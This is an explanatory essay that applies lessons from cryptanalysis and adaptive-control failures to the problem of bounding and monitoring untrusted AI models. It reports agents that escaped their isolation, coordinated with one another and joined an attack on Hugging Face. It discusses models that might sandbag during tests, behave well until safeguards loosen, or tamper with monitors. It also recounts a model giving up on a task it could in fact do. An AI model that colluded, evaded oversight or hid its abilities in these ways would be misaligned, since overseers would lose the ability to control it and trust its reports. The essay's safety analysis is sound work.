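In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported new attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type on seven-round AES, a gain of 8 to 10 bits. It is still impractical because the attacker must obtain the encryption of 2^105 chosen messages, and the full cipher has three more rounds of protection. Another works against 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while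 the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The remaining eleven rounds still protect LEA, but anyone who had judged its safety by how hard it was to attack 13 rounds would have been badly wrong.

The attack on HAWK did more damage. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its designers included researchers from Leiden and from the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. They meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. After HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took about 60 hours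 and cost roughly $100,000.

For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that is about 585 years reduced to under five minutes. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, which Anthropic notes would remove many of the scheme's attractions. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

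Earlier work had already proved that an efficient way to find a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. The two years without an attack were therefore only weak evidence that HAWK was secure.

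The model's failures were also poor evidence of its limits. When Anthropic ran several copies of it together on HAWK, one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. On AES, the model at first refused to engage with the problem and reported that the cipher was "just genuinely hard". A researcher replied that models give up because they assume the task is impossible, and that they need a good deal of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and began to make progress. If evaluators had stopped after the first runs, they would have wrongly recorded the model as incapable of progress it made after a short message.

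HAWK was not in use, so its failure harmed nobody. The American standards agency publishes candidates so that outsiders can attack them before anyone depends on them. In an earlier round, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Cryptographers are often wrong about what an attacker can do, but this process helps them find many of their errors early.

### What carries over to AI models

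Any of these ways of setting a limit could also influence the limits assumed for an untrusted AI model. The clearest danger is that the limits will depend on which safeguards are practical. AI developers pay for the safeguards and usually also decide which abilities they have to cover. If guarding against month-long plans would make a model too slow to be useful, developers have a reason to conclude that it can't carry out such plans. The NRC didn't own the plants it regulated, yet GAO still wanted the NRC's analysts kept away from the industry. By contrast, part of Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was a survey of its own employees.

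Two differences affect this comparison. When the NRC left air attacks out of the design basis threat, it could say that the federal government was responsible for stopping them. A developer that leaves out a strategy because it is too expensive to guard against may have nobody else to rely on. Also, a plant owner can't make terrorists weaker, but a developer that can't afford safeguards for its current model can take away some of the model's tools or use a less capable one, instead of assuming its current model can do less.

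AI evaluations limit the attacker for convenience whenever a red team works only on tasks that a computer can score, such as hiding a fault in a short program. Like the distance limit, this restriction lets evaluators compare safeguards and refute false claims, and it has the same weakness if nobody can say why a real model would keep to such tasks. It is also less exact than ε, because evaluators have no agreed measure of distance between tasks.

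Cryptanalysis is the closest counterpart to elicitation. A working attack sets a maximum for a cipher's strength, much as a high test score sets a minimum for a model's ability. Failing to find a better attack or get a higher score proves much less. But an untrusted model might hold back during testing, which a cipher can't do. Cryptographers can also spend years on the same public algorithm, while a developer may replace a model within months, after tests that few outsiders could repeat.

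Cryptographers can also add a safety margin more easily. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user, so 20 extra bits make that search about a million times harder. Nobody knows how to make safeguards for an AI model a million times stronger with so little effort. Evaluators work with far smaller margins, and official guidance includes no figure for them.

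HAWK also shows that a record of failed attempts can lose its value when better searchers arrive, even if what they are searching hasn't changed. The same can happen with an AI model whose parameters are fixed. If evaluators failed to draw out an ability last year and now have better training methods or a stronger model to help them, they need to try again before relying on the old result.

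## What happens when the bound is wrong?

Engineers have a long record of wrong assumptions in *adaptive control*, in which a controller estimates the system it controls from incoming data and redesigns itself as the estimates change. Some adaptive loops became unstable despite theorems guaranteeing their stability. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews methods that proved deficient "for some reason that has not been immediately apparent". He considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, and thinks they need an explanation and a remedy for each failure before they can trust it.

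### A good week, then a burst

One of these failures is *bursting*. A plant under adaptive control runs well for perhaps a week, then its output suddenly swings widely. The output settles without any repair, and some time later it swings again.

A small example shows why. Suppose a plant's next output depends on its present output y and the control signal u:

next y = a·y + b·u

The true a and b are both 0.5, but the engineer doesn't know this. The controller keeps estimates â and b̂, and chooses the u that would bring the next output to the target r if the estimates were right:

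u = (r − â·y) / b̂

If the target is constant, y and u soon stop changing. A steady output satisfies y = a·y + b·u, so y/u = b/(1 − a). Steady readings therefore determine only this ratio, which is 1 here. The estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 give the right ratio, but so do a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Small measurement errors keep shifting the estimates, and the readings cannot correct a drift from one such pair to another.

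The drift doesn't affect the steady output, but it changes how the loop responds to a disturbance. Each step multiplies any deviation from the target by a − b·â/b̂:

| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Output for a target of 1, if undisturbed | Each step multiplies a deviation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.5 |

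Once the estimate of a passes 0.75, every small deviation grows. At 0.8, a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 after twelve steps. These swings produce varied readings of y and u, which determine a and b separately, so the estimates return to about 0.5 and the loop settles. Then the readings become constant and the drift begins again. An operator who watched only the output would have seen nothing wrong until the burst.

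The condition that prevents this is *persistent excitation*. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here y and u. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every starting time t

Here I is the identity matrix. The condition requires the signals to vary enough within every window to distinguish every combination of parameters. Constant signals of y = 1 and u = 1 fail because raising one estimate and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted output unchanged. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge on the true parameters, and lists the absence of bursting among the condition's benefits.

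Because the condition applies to every window, a thorough experiment before start-up doesn't satisfy it. The engineer has to keep varying the target slightly for as long as the plant runs, which makes control a little worse. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* also points out that a controller can follow its target well without ever learning the true parameters. Operators therefore don't have to wait for perfect knowledge before running a plant, but good performance is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

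By analogy, operators learn little from months of routine use about abilities that an AI model's routine work doesn't require. If the assumed bound on the model concerns those abilities, evaluators have to keep testing them deliberately.

### Dynamics that the equations leave out

The stability theorems also assumed that the engineer knew the form of the plant's equations. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) examined what happens without this assumption. It argued that every real plant has fast dynamics that its equations omit, as well as disturbances such as the 60-hertz hum of the electricity supply.

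The plant from the two-gain example, dy/dt = y + u, illustrates their point. With u = K(r − y), any gain K above 1 stabilises it according to these equations. But suppose the motor applying u takes about a fiftieth of a second to respond, a delay the equations leave out. If the delay consists of two equal lags in a row, K must also stay below 196.

When the target is zero, a common adaptation rule raises the gain at a rate that depends on the error e:

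dK/dt = γe²

Without disturbances, the error dies away and K stops rising, but a constant hum keeps the error going. If the error swings with an amplitude of 0.1, e² averages 0.005, so K rises by 18 an hour when γ = 1. Starting from 10, K passes 196 after a little over ten hours, and the loop becomes unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the error and another signal in the controller contain sine waves of the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, which the adaptation rule adds up without limit. They also described another route to instability, in which the missing dynamics delay the response by half a cycle at some frequencies, so feedback that should oppose a swing reinforces it. They concluded that, in a practical design, engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms they had considered.

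Anderson thinks this conclusion goes too far. He describes the counterexample as one that "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and treats the failure as one that can be explained and fixed. The ten-hour example supports him, because it requires a disturbance that never stops, a rule that can only raise the gain, and no ceiling on the gain. An engineer could stop adapting whenever the error is no larger than the known hum, or limit the gain. A fixed controller with a gain of 200 would also be unstable on this plant, so missing dynamics are a danger outside adaptive control too. But Rohrs and colleagues were right that the stability proofs of the time didn't cover real plants.

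In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that limiting the gain keeps every signal bounded, whatever the command, for a class of missing dynamics that includes the counterexample. To set the limit, the engineer needs to know the largest value that a could have in dy/dt = ay + u. If a is at most 1 and the engineer wants deviations to decay at a rate of 3, the limit on K must be above 1 + 3 = 4. A limit of 5 would work and is far below 196.

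If a is really 6, however, the closed-loop pole at the gain limit is 6 − 5 = +1. The loop is then unstable, and the controller cannot raise the gain enough to stabilize it. Whether the controller can correct for a wrong assumption about a therefore depends on the bound on the gain.

### Valid only for similar controllers

Anderson also discusses the finding that a model identified under one controller may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. As a result, a change that the adaptive algorithm recommends can make the loop unstable.

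The plant with the slow motor shows how this can happen. With a gain of 2, the equation that ignores the motor predicts that deviations decay at a rate of 1, and the actual rate is about 1.04, so an engineer would reasonably accept the equation. With a gain of 200, the same equation predicts an extremely fast and stable response, but the real loop is unstable. The readings taken with a gain of 2 were accurate, but they contained very little information about the plant's behavior within a fiftieth of a second, which hardly matters until the gain is high.

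An engineer can therefore raise the gain in small steps and identify the plant again after each one. This is slower than jumping straight to the gain calculated to be best, and someone has to decide what counts as a small step. Evaluators of an AI model have a similar reason to change only a few safeguards at a time and retest the model after each change. But they have no measure of how similar two sets of safeguards are, and a change that looks small might have a large effect on the model's behavior.

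### How wrong bounds come to light

Evaluators discover some wrong bounds before any harm occurs. If the feasible set is empty, the engineer learns during design that an assumption is false. If a new AI model scores above its forecast limit in a test before release, the developer faces some delay.

Other wrong bounds become apparent through the harm they cause. This happens in bursting and in the two-gain counterexample, where the bad controller's cost became high enough for the program to reject it only after it had been connected. This may be tolerable if the plant survives the swings, because they provide the data needed to correct the mistake.

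A wrong bound may also never be exposed, because its effect stays within the error that the operators allow. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example in which the plant has a constant push that the model leaves out:

next y = 1.5y + 0.9 + u

The controller assumes the plant is "next y = θy + u" and estimates θ from the data. With a target of 1, the output settles at exactly 1, but the estimate of θ settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5. Because 1.5 × 1 + 0.9 equals 2.4 × 1, the wrong model predicts every steady reading perfectly, and more readings at that target would never reveal the mistake.

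The mistake is harmless at a target of 1, where nobody would notice it, but it can cause a failure at a slightly lower target. In Åström's equations, with his settings, the loop is stable only if the missing push divided by the target is below about 0.955. At a target of 1, this ratio is 0.9. If the operator lowers the target by 10%, to 0.9, the ratio rises to 1 and the steady state becomes unstable, which produces bursts in his simulations.

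For example, evaluators might believe that an AI model can't carry out plans longer than a day when it can actually carry out month-long ones. If the model receives only hour-long jobs, its record will look the same whether the bound is true or false. The operators might expose the error by assigning longer jobs. An untrusted model might also decide for itself when to use the ability, so the operators can't assume the wrong bound will stay harmless as long as they change nothing.

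### One chance to notice

Suppose operators notice each violation of a bound with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A recurring fault doesn't stay hidden for long, because the chance of missing it three times in a row is one in 1,000. If a single violation is enough to cause the harm, operators have only one chance to notice it, and they miss one in ten such violations.

Operators must also notice violations in time to prevent the harm. If they notice 90% of violations but can intervene before the harm in only half of those cases, 55% of the harms still happen. When a controller bursts, its swings can provide the data to correct its estimate, but correcting an estimate doesn't recover stolen data. So when harm is irreversible, detection has to come before any repair of the bound.

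Early detection can reduce the overall risk considerably. In the first worked example of the risk formula, detecting and stopping nine in ten of the harms that follow a failed bound would lower the ceiling on risk from 10.9% to 1.9%. But the operators need evidence that this detection rate applies to a model outside the bound. If they measured it on violations their own red team invented, a more capable model may evade detection more often than the red team did.

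In a 2026 incident, a bound failed despite early evidence against it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in July roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The assumption that the agents worked separately, a coordination bound, was wrong. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, so the failure also undermined any capability bound based on what one agent could do.

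The failure was discovered through the harm it caused. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew which AI model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that the company connected the alert to the attack the next day.

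One of OpenAI's teams had seen evidence against the bound about eight weeks earlier, in late May, when it observed agents communicating with each other. The people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not recognize the significance of that observation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that staff investigated an alert on 27 June and linked it to communication between agents, but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Those who saw the evidence could have exposed the wrong bound before the attack if they had recognized that it contradicted an assumption the safeguards depended on.

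### Watching the assumption itself

One remedy is to monitor the assumption separately from the behaviour it is supposed to guarantee. In the bursting example, the output stays on target while the estimates drift. But an engineer who checks for persistent excitation can see as soon as the readings become constant, days before the burst, that the data are no longer enough to estimate each parameter separately.

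For an AI system, this means looking for any communication between agents that are supposed to be isolated, even if the messages seem harmless. It also means checking whether a model knows something about its safeguards that the evaluators assumed it didn't.

Each assumption needs its own monitor, and each monitor produces false alarms. If a company makes 10,000 runs a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have ten false alarms to investigate every day. After a few hundred of these, they may be less careful with the next. An alarm is also useful only if people respond to it adequately, as the alert of 27 June shows. Operators can make an adequate response more likely by deciding beforehand which alarms will stop a run, so that nobody has to argue for stopping it under pressure. Monitoring still fails if nobody wrote the assumption down, or if the model can tamper with the monitor.

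OpenAI goes further and recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continually try to break the guarantees. It argues that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because production environments change quickly and a combination of unrelated changes can open a gap. Like persistent excitation, this approach relies on deliberate tests for as long as the system runs. The testing uses computing power and requires operators to run agents that are good at attacking the operators' own systems. It also gives false confidence if those agents are weaker than the model they stand in for.

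### Discarding old data

When a plant may have changed, engineers often use *exponential forgetting*, which gives a reading from k steps ago a weight of λᵏ, where λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.99, a reading from 500 steps ago has less than 1% of the weight of a new one, so the estimates can follow a gradual change.

According to *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020), forgetting works well when the signals are persistently exciting. Otherwise, the estimator discards old information without replacing it. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls the result *covariance windup*, in which the estimator's measure of its own uncertainty may grow without limit. If the new readings contain no information about some combination of parameters, the uncertainty about it grows by a factor of 1/0.99 at each step. After 1,000 steps it is about 23,000 times as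 large. A small measurement error can then move the estimates a long way, so forgetting can make bursting more likely.

Engineers can instead use *directional forgetting*, which discards old information only where new readings replace it. Its remaining weakness is that it keeps old information wherever there are no new readings, even if the plant has changed there too.

If better elicitation methods have made some of an AI model's test failures outdated, evaluators can keep its successes and discard only those failures, as long as its parameters, tools and computing time are the same. But until they run new tests, they have no upper limit on the abilities concerned and have to treat the bound as having lapsed.

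### Falling back to a wider set

When data contradict a bound, operators can switch to a wider uncertainty set and to safeguards designed for it. They need to prepare both in advance, because the harm may occur before new safeguards can be designed. Switching reduces performance, as in Schuster's example.

A controller can limit this drawback by using the wide set only when the plant is close to danger. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) describes a safety filter that does this. A function h measures how far the plant is from the edge of its safe region, with h = 0 at the edge. Well inside the region, the filter acts as if adaptation has succeeded and the plant behaves as intended. Near the edge, it chooses an action that is safe for every plant in the uncertainty set. In between, it blends the two approaches, with a weight β on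 the worst case.

For example, the filter might use the worst case alone when h is below 0.1, and ignore it when h is above 0.2. Halfway between, at h = 0.15, β is 0.5. A transition zone this narrow can make the control signal switch rapidly back and forth, so Fisher and colleagues widen the zone while the plant is still following its intended path poorly. They leave a principled way of choosing the width to future work.

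Operators of an AI model could similarly reserve their strictest checks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting backups or sending data outside the company. This assumes they can recognise when the model is close to causing harm, but a series of actions that each look harmless might bring it to that point.

The wider set is still a bound, and Fisher and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the true parameters are somewhere in the set the engineer specified. If one surprise has shown that the narrow set was wrong, the operators have some reason to doubt the wide one too, particularly if the same people chose both using the same evidence. An empty feasible set also doesn't show which assumption is false, so the operators may widen the wrong one.

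### A safe default

If no model of the plant fits the data, or every safeguard design has failed, operators need a default action that is safe without a model. For a heater, this might be switching it off. The default has to be simple enough that it doesn't depend on the assumptions that have just failed.

Some plants have no such action. If the control signal u in dy/dt = y + u is set to zero, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 1 in less than five seconds. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop either. Stopping an AI model is usually easier, but it causes disruption once a hospital or a power company depends on the model. Operators who want to be able to stop it therefore need to maintain another way of doing the work.

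They also have to be willing to stop on weak evidence. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as stopping, then stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of the harm is above 0.1% and stopping would prevent it. Most of these stops will be unnecessary, which makes the policy hard to maintain.

A default also can't undo what has already happened. OpenAI stopped the evaluations soon after its alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials.

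### Buffers that shrink

A fixed safety margin has to be wide enough to cover what the designer doesn't know at the start, and it stays that wide after the designer has learned more. Fisher and colleagues propose a buffer that shrinks. Their controller steers an idealised model of the plant, and the real plant follows it. The buffer keeps the model's distance from the edge of the safe region larger than the gap between the model and the plant. As the plant follows more closely, the buffer shrinks and the model can move nearer to the edge.

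They prove that the plant never leaves the safe region and that the buffer eventually falls to a small value chosen in advance. The proof doesn't require persistent excitation, because safety depends on how closely the plant follows the model, not on whether the parameter estimates are correct. Earlier methods that used learning to shrink the buffer generally required persistent excitation, extensive training beforehand, or very strong control responses.

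The method is cautious only at the beginning, but the initial uncertainty still matters. In a simple case where the plant starts in the same state as the idealised model, the gap can never exceed

E = (initial error in the parameters) / √γ

where γ is the speed of adaptation. An initial error of 2 and a speed of 4 give a limit of 1. The guarantee may then fail if part of the safe region is less than 1 unit wide, because a plant avoiding one edge could run into the other. Faster adaptation would reduce the limit, but it could also make the controller react more strongly to dynamics that the equations leave out, as in Rohrs's counterexample. The proof also assumes that the plant's parameters are constant and lie in a known set. If the set is larger than necessary, the plant stays further from the edge than it has to until adaptation is complete.

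Operators who applied this remedy to an untrusted AI model would be making a mistake if they relaxed the safeguards solely because the model kept behaving as expected. Unlike Fisher and colleagues' plant, the model could behave well until the buffer was small enough for its purposes. Operators could instead relax the safeguards only when they have evidence that the model can't produce simply by behaving well, such as confirmation that they have removed a tool it would need.

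Even in ordinary control engineering, the buffer can't be zero. A controller measures the plant at intervals, and the buffer has to cover the distance the plant can move between two measurements. If the plant can move 2 metres a second and the controller measures it twenty times a second, the buffer must be at least 10 centimetres. For an AI model, the buffer must cover at least the harm the model could do between two checks.
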